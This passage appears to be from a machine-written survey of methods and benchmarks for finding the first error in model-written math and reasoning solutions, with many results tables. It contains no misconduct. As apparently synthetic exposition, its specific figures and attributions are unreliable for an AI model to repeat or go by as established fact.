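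| Verifier | Method | 1 sum | 6 sums | 15 sums | 28 sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Single reading | 82.3 | 89.5 | 72.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Separate checks | 97.1 | 89.6 | 84.8 | 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Single reading | 99.6 | 93.3 | 46.3 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Separate checks | 98.7 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.1 |

The larger model could do the arithmetic, since it was almost always right when it checked one sum at a time, but it probably didn't do all of it in a single reading. Fang and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model wrote about 150 tokens per triangle in a single reading and almost 2,800 with separate checks. A model can hardly redo 28 sums of large numbers in 150 tokens. The prompt for the single reading did ask the model to examine every equation, and the model's output looked like a step-by-step check. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether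 dividing the task helps by itself or mainly because it makes the model do the arithmetic.

### Checking in order and stopping at the first failure

Fang and colleagues' method, Graph of Verification, links each statement in a solution to the statements that depend on it. It orders the statements so that each comes after the ones it relies on, then has the model check one unit at a time. A unit can be a single sum or a whole paragraph, and in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) it can be half of a proof. If the model judges a unit incorrect, Graph of Verification reports it as the first error and stops.

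For ProcessBench, the model checks one numbered step at a time. Its input is the problem, the steps it has already accepted, and the current step. In one problem, Mario needs snowshoes for six dogs with four legs each. The solution correctly counts 24 legs, but then assumes one pair per leg and concludes that he needs 24 pairs. The model accepted this deduction when it checked the whole solution in one pass, but when it checked the step separately, it found that a pair covers two legs, so 12 pairs are enough.

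Fang and colleagues tested six models on three of the four ProcessBench subsets. Checking in order gave a higher F1 in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and subset, and the same F1 in the other. The table shows some of the underlying percentages.

| Model and subset | Single reading: correct solutions accepted | Single reading: errors located | In order: correct solutions accepted | In order: errors located |
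|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 66.3 | 36.7 | 89.1 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 97.9 | 43.0 | 94.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, OlympiadBench | 90.0 | 22.4 | 79.9 | 55.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GSM8K | 96.9 | 66.2 | 92.2 | 68.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, OlympiadBench | 90.0 | 30.9 | 64.6 | 57.0 |

Fang and colleagues took the single-reading figures from the ProcessBench leaderboard and did not rerun that baseline, so differences in sampling may account for part of the gap. On GSM8K, the separate checks also produced about five times as much text and cost 3.6 times as much. On the number triangles, they cost 9.5 times as much.

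The main drawback is that false alarms accumulate across steps. If a verifier wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, it accepts a correct ten-step solution with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Llama-3.3-70B accepts 64.6% of correct OlympiadBench solutions, which have 8.7 steps on average. Under the same assumption, this corresponds to wrongly rejecting only about 5% of correct steps.

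A missed error causes a different problem, because the prompt presents the accepted steps as correct. If the verifier wrongly accepts step 2 of the cosine solution, it will find nothing wrong with step 3, which correctly turns cos(−28°) into cos 28°. It may then accept the whole solution unless it compares the final answer with the original equation.

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) checks a list of key claims in the same way. According to the paper, the first failed claim is the first important error provided that the claims cover the solution and keep its order, and that the checks are reliable.

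### Checking a step against its premises only

Showing the model every earlier step may distract it with irrelevant material. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, therefore show it only the step's premises. They define these as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, so that removing any one of them would make verification impossible. Their method, PARC, works as follows:

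1. For each step, the model lists the earlier steps that it directly uses.
2. The model checks the step alone for mathematical errors, and then checks whether it follows logically from its premises.
3. A program follows the links and marks every sound step that has a wrong premise. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an *accumulation error*.

In the cosine solution, step 2 uses the result of step 1 and fails because it applies a false identity. Step 3 is sound in itself but uses the result of step 2, so the program marks it as an accumulation error.

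To test the method, they collected solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from four datasets. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled the premises and errors, and they found problems with the error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they checked by hand. In the baseline, the model also labelled one step at a time, but it was given all the earlier steps. Comparing PARC with this baseline is a fairer test of the restricted view than comparing it with a single reading of the whole solution, though PARC also splits the judgement into separate questions. The table shows the percentage of steps labelled correctly in flawed GSM8K solutions.

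| Model | Earlier steps shown | Correct steps | Steps with an error of their own | Sound steps built on an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | All | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Premises only | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | All | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o | Premises only | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The largest gains are on the steps in the last column, which always come after the first error, so these gains matter little for finding it. The gains on steps with an error of their own are more relevant, at 14 points for Llama and 7 for GPT-4o. Even these don't show how often the models found the *first* error, because the study scored all the steps.

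The restricted view also made models more likely to reject correct steps. The effect was largest for Llama-3.1-8B. On MATH, its accuracy on the steps of correct solutions fell from 90.6% to 51.0%, and its overall accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%. A missing premise can make a sound step look unsupported, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, found only 82% of the premises on MATH. The strongest models mostly found around 90% or more. Giving them o1-preview's list of premises instead of their own made little difference on most of the datasets, so their remaining mistakes came mainly from misjudging the steps.

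### Repeating the search until the answer is stable

A model may name different steps as the first error on different attempts. A majority vote helps only if the right step is already the most common answer. In *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead have each verifier reconsider its own answer. Five copies of a model each name a step and explain their choice. In each later round, each copy receives only its own previous answer and explanation, checks them, and answers again. The process ends when the most common answer has stayed the same for three rounds without losing votes, or after ten rounds.

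In one example, Julia buys a package of spoons and her husband gives her a package of 5. Step 1 of the solution adds 5 + 5, although the problem doesn't give the size of Julia's package. Three verifiers first select steps 1, 0 and 0, so a majority vote would wrongly select step 0. After rechecking their answers, all three select step 1, and they select it again in the next round.

The table gives the localisation F1 on ProcessBench for this method, a single answer, a vote among five answers, and a debate in which five copies of the model see one another's answers before responding again.

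| Model | Single answer | Vote | Debate | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 29.3 | 48.9 | 57.6 | 67.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.8 | 64.8 | 61.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 65.9 | 66.8 | 69.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.3 | 17.6 | 17.7 | 22.5 |

Guo and colleagues suggest that debate can go wrong because a mistaken verifier often writes a long, persuasive argument, while a correct one has little to add. Their method avoids this by keeping the verifiers apart, but it uses more computation. The Qwen model needed 3.3 rounds on average, or about 17 answers per solution, compared with 5 for the vote and 10 for the debate. A vote among 17 answers would be a fairer comparison.

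With the Llama model, one verifier repeatedly checking itself scored 53.5, and five verifiers with a single recheck scored 55.1, so the full method needed both the repetition and the vote. Its gain was large with Llama but only 6.6 points with GPT-4o. Part of the Llama gain may come from replacing unusable answers, which were common among the untrained models in the ThinkPRM study. More rechecking doesn't always help. When the Qwen model had to complete all ten rounds, its F1 stayed the same on ProcessBench and fell from 57.7 to 53.7 on PRM800K. A stable answer can also be wrong, because a verifier may misinterpret a step the same way every time.

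### When the error shows up later than it occurs

Checking in order works only if the verifier recognises the faulty step when it reaches it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* describes a case where this fails, on a question about a ten-year-old boy with diabetes. Step 2 of the reasoning makes an unsupported causal claim, and steps 3 and 4 add plausible statements about genes and immune cells. Step 5 mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. The verifier, Graph of Verification, identified step 5 as the first error instead of step 2, the labelled answer.

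One way to help a verifier find the first wrong step is to warn it that an error may not be visible right away. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) prompts the model to find the step that derailed the reasoning, "not just the step where the failure ultimately becomes visible". The prompt also explains that a misread problem or an unjustified assumption can look fine for several steps before it leads to a wrong answer.

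A perfect checker wouldn't need the warning, because it would always stop at the first error. The delay arises because real verifiers accept some steps that they should reject. PRO, the method proposed in the diabetes paper, tries to compensate by also looking at what comes next:

1. *Incoming test.* The model judges whether the problem and the accepted steps support the current step. If they don't, PRO flags the step.
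2. *Outgoing test.* The model judges whether the current step is a valid basis for the next one. The last step passes automatically.
3. *Closer check.* If a step passes the incoming test but fails the outgoing one, the model breaks it and the next step into smaller units and checks them again. If the problem remains, PRO flags the step.
4. *Shortlist.* Once PRO has flagged a step, the model reads the whole solution and proposes possible sources of the error. The list has up to five candidates and always includes the flagged step.
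5. *Repair test.* The model rewrites each candidate on the basis of the steps before it, then applies the incoming and outgoing tests to the new version.
6. *Choice.* The model picks a source, taking into account the order of the candidates, the flagged step and the repair results.

If PRO flags nothing, it accepts the solution.

The paper proves that adding the outgoing test can make the first warning come earlier but never later. This follows from the definitions, since PRO takes the earliest warning and the extra test can only add warnings. But an earlier warning can be less accurate. Step 1 of the cosine solution is correct, but step 2 doesn't follow from it, so step 1 should fail the outgoing test. PRO would then flag step 1, one step too early, and the later stages would have to move the answer to step 2.

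The repair test may not identify the first wrong step. Rewriting step 1 changes nothing important, because it was already right, and step 2 still doesn't follow from it. Rewriting step 2 gives cos 208° = −cos 28°, which passes the incoming test. But step 3 still starts from cos(−28°), so the corrected step 2 could fail the outgoing test. The same can happen whenever later steps use a wrong value, because PRO rewrites only the candidate step and leaves the rest unchanged. The final choice therefore depends heavily on the model's judgement.

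A shortlist of possible errors is also useful because assessing a specific objection is easier than searching a whole solution. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also has one component propose possible errors and another check each of them for this reason.

### Does dividing the solution help?

The PRO paper compares all these ways of dividing a solution, except temporal consistency, on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. Each cell gives the percentage of correct solutions accepted, then the percentage of errors located.

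| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 98.4 / 45.9 | 93.3 / 65.7 | 79.3 / 80.7 | 94.3 / 68.6 |
| PARC | 83.9 / 58.0 | 75.1 / 68.6 | 82.9 / 77.8 | 89.1 / 63.8 |
| Graph of Verification | 94.8 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 71.0 | 95.3 / 79.7 | 93.3 / 68.6 |
| PRO | 94.3 / 68.1 | 90.7 / 76.8 | 95.3 / 80.7 | 92.7 / 70.5 |

The benefit depends on the model. With Qwen2.5-32B, PRO located many more errors than a single reading (68.1% compared with 45.9%) and lost little accuracy on correct solutions. DeepSeek-V3.2 located the same share of errors either way, but PRO greatly reduced its false alarms. Llama-3.3-70B barely changed with PRO, and with PARC it did worse than a single reading on both measures.

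The single-reading results again come from the leaderboard, not a new run. The two papers give different leaderboard figures for Qwen2.5-32B on these cases. One reports that it located 45.9% of errors, and the other reports 43.0%. This 2.9-point difference is small compared with Qwen2.5-32B's gain but larger than Llama's gain.

Graph of Verification, which looks only at earlier steps, already achieved most of the improvement. With Qwen2.5-32B, the two methods located the same number of errors, and PRO accepted one fewer correct solution. With Qwen2.5-72B, PRO located 12 more of the 207 errors but wrongly rejected 13 more of the 193 correct solutions. It located two more errors with DeepSeek and four more with Llama. These results support checking steps in order much more strongly than they support tracing an error back from its consequences.

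The medical test looks more favourable to PRO at first. It uses 225 chains of medical reasoning and altered versions of them, each with an error inserted at a known step. The cells again show correct chains accepted and errors located.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 98.7 / 17.8 | 84.9 / 27.1 | 33.3 / 44.9 | 95.6 / 11.6 |
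| Graph of Verification | 81.8 / 27.6 | 80.4 / 28.9 | 59.1 / 33.8 | 88.4 / 12.4 |
| PRO | 71.1 / 40.0 | 72.4 / 38.2 | 48.9 / 42.2 | 86.7 / 27.1 |

PRO had the highest F1 with all four models. With three of them, it located more errors than a single reading did but also rejected more correct chains. For Qwen2.5-32B, F1 rose from about 30 to 51, while the share of all 450 chains that it handled correctly fell from 58% to 56%. F1 rose because it is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed chains and accuracy on correct chains, and these were closer together with PRO. With the fourth model, DeepSeek, PRO accepted more of the correct chains but located slightly fewer errors. Even PRO missed the exact step in more than half of the flawed chains.

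On the number triangles, the paper compares PRO only with Graph of Verification, using Llama-3.3-70B. As the number of starting values rose from 2 to 4, 6 and 8, F1 fell from 99.4 to 90.6, 72.3 and 46.6 for Graph of Verification, and from 98.4 to 94.1, 79.8 and 56.5 for PRO. PRO went from 1 point behind to about 10 points ahead. The paper concludes that tracing an error backwards helps more when the error has further to spread.

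This task isn't a good test of that explanation, because each sum can be checked as soon as it appears, using only the two numbers above it. Later sums that use a wrong result can still be added correctly. False alarms would produce a similar decline as they accumulate over more sums. If a verifier checked every sum separately and wrongly rejected 3% of the correct ones, but made no other mistakes, F1 would fall from about 98 with one sum to the low 50s with 28. PRO's later stages may simply correct some false alarms by choosing a different step.

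The paper also removed parts of PRO, using Qwen2.5-32B on the GSM8K cases:

| Version | Errors located (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain check in order | 56.3 | 68.6 |
| Without the outgoing test | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| Without the closer check | 50.7 | 64.5 |
| Without the final choice among candidates | 44.9 | 57.8 |
| Full PRO | 68.1 | 79.1 |

Two of the partial versions did worse than the plain one. This fits the cosine example, in which the outgoing test flags an error one step too early and the later stages must correct it. The plain version was also much weaker than Graph of Verification, which located 68.1% of the errors with the same model, so part of PRO's apparent gain comes from comparing it with a weak baseline.

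The figures also imply that PRO accepted about 81% of the correct solutions without the final choice and 94% with it. The final choice shouldn't affect this rate, because PRO makes it only after deciding that a solution is flawed, and must then name a step. The two versions probably differed in some other way as well.

### Naming the error too late or too early

Localisation F1 treats all wrong locations alike, but some are more harmful than others. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) call it a *soundness mistake* when a verifier names a step after the first error or accepts the whole flawed solution, and a *completeness mistake* when it names a step before the first error or rejects a correct solution. A late answer lets a system continue from a false result, whereas after an early one the system loses correct work but can often try again.

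Balcan and colleagues study how a verifier can learn from its mistakes. The verifier starts with a finite set of candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is always right. It then receives solutions one at a time, in any order, even the least helpful. For each solution, it marks the first error or accepts the whole solution, and is then told the correct verdict.

If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. The verifier can name the first step that at least half of the remaining rules reject. If that step is too early, the rules that rejected it were wrong, and if it is too late, the rules that accepted the true error were wrong. Either way, the verifier can discard at least half of the remaining rules, so it makes at most 10 mistakes when it starts with 1,024 rules.

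A verifier that must never be too late can make far more mistakes, because it has to reject a step if even one remaining rule rejects it. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules rejects a single, different kind of step. The verifier may then wrongly reject 1,023 kinds of step, eliminating one rule each time. Balcan and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules, no method that avoids late answers can guarantee fewer mistakes than the number of rules minus one.

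If a single late answer is allowed, the verifier in the example could accept every step until it misses an error, and that one mistake would identify the right rule. The result shows that ruling out late answers can lead to many more mistakes, even when the rules are simple. It doesn't predict how often an actual language model will be wrong, because it assumes that one of the candidate rules is perfect and that the verifier always learns afterwards where the first error was.

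### How developers make labels for first errors

Training and testing a verifier requires solutions with known first errors. The most direct method is to have people mark them, as Zheng and colleagues did for ProcessBench. This method covers errors that models actually make, but it is expensive. In under 1% of ProcessBench solutions, the final answer was wrong but the annotators found no error. The team discarded these solutions, most of which were for olympiad-level problems.

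A second method labels each step by sampling continuations from it. A step gets a good label if the continuations often reach the right final answer. GenPRM used this method for one of its two sets of labels. Math-Shepherd, one of the process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested, was also trained on labels of this kind.

Nobody has to read the steps, so this scales easily. However, it measures whether a model can still reach the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct. If the model often corrects the missing minus sign in the cosine solution, step 2 will be labeled correct despite the error. If the problem is too hard for the model, a correct step may be labeled incorrect.

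A third approach is to insert an error at a known place. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start with a chain of logical deductions that a program has proved correct. They change one step in a way that fits the rule it uses, for example by reversing the direction of an inference, and the program recomputes all the later steps from the false result. A change can turn one correct deduction into another, so for most types of error the program also checks whether the altered conclusion follows from the earlier steps, and discards the example if it does. They then translate both chains into ordinary language, using the same names and background.

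For the cosine problem, this would mean taking a correct solution, replacing −cos 28° with cos 28°, and recomputing the answer as 28. The altered solution would look consistent from there on, and its first error would be known.

Chi and Wang trained Llama-3.1-8B on these logical chains and tested it on the mathematics problems in ProcessBench. Its average F1 rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and to 19.2 with 20,000. The training carried over to another subject, though 19.2 is very low. In logical reasoning, using the trained model to choose among eight solutions raised average accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1%. The best alternative they trained from the same model reached 57.5%.

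Chi and Wang also gave other models 100 chains of 7 to 10 steps with inserted errors. Gemini 3.1 labelled 94.1% of the steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of the chains. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Chi and Wang take this as evidence that finding the first error is a different skill from judging steps. But the gap may arise only because a verifier must judge several steps correctly in a row to find the first error. A model that judges 94.1% of steps correctly, with independent mistakes, would get five in a row right only 74% of the time.

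Inserted errors can also make a verifier look better than it is. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions and adjust the later steps to match. With PARC, GPT-4o labelled 86.7% of the steps correctly in the altered GSM8K solutions, but 65.2% in solutions with natural errors, which models make on their own. The medical and number-triangle tests of PRO use inserted errors, so its results there may not carry over to natural ones.

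Strong models can now mark naturally occurring errors directly. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra to find the errors in wrong solutions without showing it the reference answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, checked 48 of the marked positions and confirmed 42 as real errors. Sol checked only positions that Astra had marked, so the result doesn't measure how often Astra missed an earlier error.

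## What changes when solutions are long or have no final answer to check?

Most of the verifiers described so far checked short solutions to problems with one final answer. Many proofs have no final answer, so a verifier can't check them by solving the problem separately and comparing results. A reasoning model's chain of thought, the long text it writes while working on a problem, usually ends in an answer but may contain mistakes that the model later corrects. In both cases, it is harder to decide what counts as the first error and to find it.

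### Gaps in a proof

A verifier can sometimes test a false claim in a proof with numbers, but it has to choose the numbers itself. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from an olympiad solution, which claims that every root of *r*ᵏ + *r*ᵏ⁻¹ + … + *r* − *k* = 0, apart from *r* = 1, has an absolute value below 1. For *k* = 2, the left side is *r*² + *r* − 2, or (*r* − 1)(*r* + 2), so −2 is also a root and the claim is false. The claim contains no number to recompute, so a verifier finds the error this way only if it chooses to try *k* = 2.

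A missing argument is harder to catch, because everything the proof states may be true. Suppose a proof goes from *x*² = 3*x* to *x* = 3. If *x* is the length of a triangle's side, any reader can add that *x* isn't zero. If *x* can be any number, the step loses the solution *x* = 0. The step looks the same in both cases, so the verifier has to work out whether the missing reason matters.

As with short solutions, benchmarks differ on which gaps count as errors. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of competition solutions, requires each step to correctly state, justify and apply the results it relies on. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) told their annotators to tolerate a flaw that two or three sentences could fix.

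Verifiers tend to be too lenient about gaps in reasoning. In one of the Hard2Verify solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided an argument into cases and left one out. The annotators rejected both steps, but Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted them.

### Mistakes that the chain corrects

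Suppose the cosine solution had continued to a step 4. Because cos 208° must be negative, this step restores the minus sign missing from step 2 and gets the right answer, 152. By the definition used so far, and by Yeadon and colleagues' rule for physics solutions, the first error is still in step 2.

The verification prompt in *OPV* gives a different result because it counts a step as correct if a later revision properly fixes it. If there are several revisions, only the last one matters. If the model tries several approaches, the solution passes as long as its conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound. The extended cosine solution would therefore have no error, and the right output would be −1.

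In effect, this rule redefines the first error as the earliest wrong step that the final argument still depends on. A verifier can't stop at the first false statement, because the correction may come many steps later. A verifier that checks each step against only the earlier ones, as Graph of Verification does, would reject step 2 too soon.

A verifier also cannot assume that every attempted correction succeeds. For *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had annotators examine where reasoning models reconsidered their work. About 68% of these reflections did not help the model reach the right answer.

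### Finding every error in a long chain

DeltaBench, a benchmark by He and colleagues, doesn't require a choice between the two definitions. Its 1,236 chains come from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. They cover mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, and average about 4,400 tokens. GPT-4 divided each chain into an average of 16 sections, one for each subtask. Annotators marked every section that contained an error, and separately recorded whether a section reconsidered earlier work and whether it did so correctly. In the extended cosine solution, they would mark both the mistake and the successful correction.

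A verifier has to list all the wrong sections. Its score is an ordinary F1, the harmonic mean of *precision* (the share of reported sections that are actually wrong) and *recall* (the share of wrong sections that it reports), averaged over the chains. GPT-4-turbo had the highest score, 40.8, with a precision of 37% and a recall of 57%. The best process reward model scored 29.2, and o1-mini scored 19.9, compared with 87.9 on ProcessBench. Those two o1-mini scores come from different tasks, but o1-mini also fell relative to GPT-4o, which it beat on ProcessBench and trailed by 11 points here.

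The critics did worse as the chains got longer, and clearly worse at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than at 1,000 to 3,000. The process reward models, which score one section at a time, varied less with length but were less accurate overall. Performance also depended on the type of error. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had an F1 of 36 on calculation errors and 23 on strategy errors. He and colleagues chose chains that were likely to contain errors, so these results don't show how often a verifier would reject a fully correct chain.

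Newer models score only modestly higher. Wang and colleagues report F1 scores, as DeltaBench defines them, of 43.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 47.9 for three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b that discussed their findings.

### Checking a summary of the reasoning

Wu and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty by checking a summary of the chain instead of the chain itself. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first rewrites the chain as a short solution that keeps the calculations and cases leading to the answer and drops abandoned attempts. The verifier, OPV, then reads this summary and identifies its first wrong step, or returns −1 if it finds none. For the extended cosine solution, the summary would go straight from cos 208° to −cos 28°, leaving out the corrected mistake.

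The shorter text also made it practical to pay experts for labels. In each round, the current verifier checked every solution several times. Its consistency on a solution was the share of checks that gave the most common answer, so answers of 3, 3, 5 and −1 would give 50%. The experts mostly received the solutions with the lowest consistency, along with a random sample of those with high consistency in case the verifier was consistently wrong. They labelled more than 40,000 solutions.

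The team used these labels to train a 32-billion-parameter model, partly by reinforcement learning. The reward was −1 for a wrong verdict and λᵈ for a right one, where *d* is the distance between the step the model named and the labelled step, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, naming the exact step would earn 1 and naming a step two places away would earn 0.25. The model therefore earns some reward for recognising a flawed solution even if it names the wrong step, whereas localisation F1 gives no credit in that case.

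The test set, OPV-Bench, has 2,202 summarised solutions, about half of them flawed. Three experts read each one, and either all three had to agree that it was correct or at least two had to place an error within two steps of each other. The table shows accuracy over all solutions, without reference answers and with a vote among eight checks.

| Verifier | Exact step | Within one step | Verdict only |
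|---|---|---|---|
| OPV | 71.9 | 78.2 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (OPV before training) | 61.7 | 65.0 | 69.4 |
| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 61.0 | 67.0 | 75.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.9 | 66.8 | 75.6 |

The paper's headline comparison, an F1 of 83.1 for OPV and 76.3 for Qwen3-Max-Preview, gives credit for detecting any error in a flawed solution. When the verifier has to name the exact step, the scores are 74.7 and 67.3. (This F1 combines precision and recall on the correct solutions, so it is not localisation F1.)

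Part of OPV's lead may come from learning this benchmark's rules, such as which small flaws to tolerate. On ProcessBench, it was less accurate than Qwen3-Max-Preview at naming the exact step (80.9% versus 84.4%). All the verifiers in the table read summaries, so the comparison doesn't show whether checking a summary gives more accurate verdicts than checking the full chain.

A bad summary can also mislead the verifier. Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 mathematical solutions from a training set whose creators had checked only the final answers. This time, the summaries were the short solutions that the original model had written after its reasoning. OPV flagged about 8% of them, and experts confirmed an error in 44 of the 50 flagged solutions they examined. Two of the other six were false alarms because the summary had left out part of a sound argument. A summariser could also correct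 a faulty step without noting the change, and the verifier would then accept an argument that the original model never made.

### Hard2Verify and its strict rule

Hard2Verify tests verifiers on full, exam-style solutions written by strong models. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for university students. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended problems. Annotators, most with advanced degrees in mathematics, spent more than 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were correct throughout.

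A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake or follows from an earlier mistake, so PARC's accumulation errors count as wrong. This rule matches competition marking, where a proof must be right throughout to get full marks.

The benchmark scores verifiers on judging each step, judging the whole solution and locating the first error. Each score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct items and accuracy on wrong ones, and the first-error score is the same as localisation F1.

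| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The strict rule helps explain why the numbers in the first column can be so much higher than those in the last. Suppose a proof has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and a mistake in step 4 makes that step and all later ones wrong. A verifier that rejects only steps 5 to 9 finds five of the six wrong steps and reaches the right verdict, but it gets no credit for locating the first error.

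The weaker verifiers failed because they accepted almost every step. Llama-3.3-70B had scored 58.0 on ProcessBench and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 78.3. ProcessBench results are therefore a poor guide to how well a verifier will check difficult proofs.

Some models found the first error better when they labelled every step than when they were asked for the error directly. Pandit and colleagues took the first step each model rejected as its answer. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8 and GPT-5's from 69.7 to 75.7, but Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The team suggests that labelling each step makes a model look more closely, which helps only if it can judge the steps well.

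Longer reasoning helped more consistently. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. With the smaller gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote among up to 16 low-effort checks was hardly better than a single check.

Scores on individual steps have not clearly risen since. With the original prompt, Wang and colleagues measured 85.3 for GPT-5.4, close to the 85.8 for GPT-5. With their own prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score is well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1, but the two were measured with different prompts. Under the new prompt, the verifier must list defects and the steps they affect, so a verifier that reports only the source of an error loses credit for the later steps that depend on it.

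### Rejecting a proof if any check finds an error

Majority voting does little to improve proof verification because only a minority of the checks may catch a subtle error. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* instead proposes checking a proof several times and rejecting it if any check reports an error.

Suppose that each check finds the error in a flawed proof with probability *p*, and wrongly reports an error in a correct proof with probability *q*. If *k* checks are independent, the rule gives

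- share of flawed proofs rejected = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ
- share of correct proofs rejected = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.05, the expected results for 50 flawed and 50 correct proofs are:

| Checks per proof (*k*) | Missed errors | False alarms | Wrong verdicts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 2.5 | 32.5 |
| 2 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 16.8 | 17.7 |

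A majority vote among three checks would reject only 35% of the flawed proofs, fewer than a single check does, whereas rejecting a proof when any of the three reports an error would catch 78%. But each extra check adds false alarms, and by *k* = 8 these outweigh the additional errors caught. The best *k* depends on which mistake is worse. Someone about to publish a proof may accept many false alarms to avoid missing one error.

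Real checks are not independent. If a model misreads a step the same way every time, more checks won't find the error, so the number of missed errors stops falling much earlier than in the table.

The paper also varies how much of the proof each check covers. In its *progressive* version, the model checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as a round finds an error. Each check shows the full proof but directs the model to the part being checked. On 1,000 olympiad proofs with human grades, GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs in a single reading and rejected about 66% of the flawed ones (inferred from its score). With up to seven progressive checks, it accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and rejected 81.6% of the flawed ones.

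Some of the extra false alarms were valid objections. The team reviewed cases where the progressive method had rejected a proof that the graders considered correct. Of GPT-5's 20 cases, 9 involved a serious error that the graders had missed, 9 a minor flaw, and only 2 a baseless objection. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. The reviewers were testing their own method and knew which objections they were judging, so the exact proportions are uncertain. Still, a strong verifier's measured score on such benchmarks may be too low.

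Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage for pooling reports on Hard2Verify. They had several models, or several copies of one model, list errors separately and then discuss them. Three copies of gpt-oss-120b scored 82.3 this way, 13 points above the best single copy. Across six panels, a majority vote scored about 9 to 26 points lower than discussion, because the members seldom flagged exactly the same steps. Pooling all the reported errors without discussion gave most of the benefit and beat discussion in two of the six panels.

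### Translating a proof into separate modules

A proof written in a formal language such as Lean is easy to check because every statement has one meaning and a program can examine each lemma separately. But translating research mathematics into Lean can take experts months or years. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to keep much of this structure in ordinary mathematical language. They divide a proof into *modules*, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Each module also records which assumptions it inherits from a larger result and which other conclusions it uses, and these references cannot be circular.

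A single language model does all the work, without special training:

1. *Translation.* The model rewrites the proof as a theorem supported by propositions and lemmas. The instructions forbid it to repair, strengthen or add arguments. Separate calls compare each module with the original, and the model can revise the translation twice.
2. *Module checks.* In a new call for each module, the model sees the module, its inherited assumptions and the statements of the earlier results it may use. It assumes that those results are true, and decides whether the module's proof establishes its conclusion.
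3. *Calibration.* The model compares the reported errors with the original proof and discards those that are harmless or that came from the translation. It also grades each original step again and can add errors that the module checks missed.
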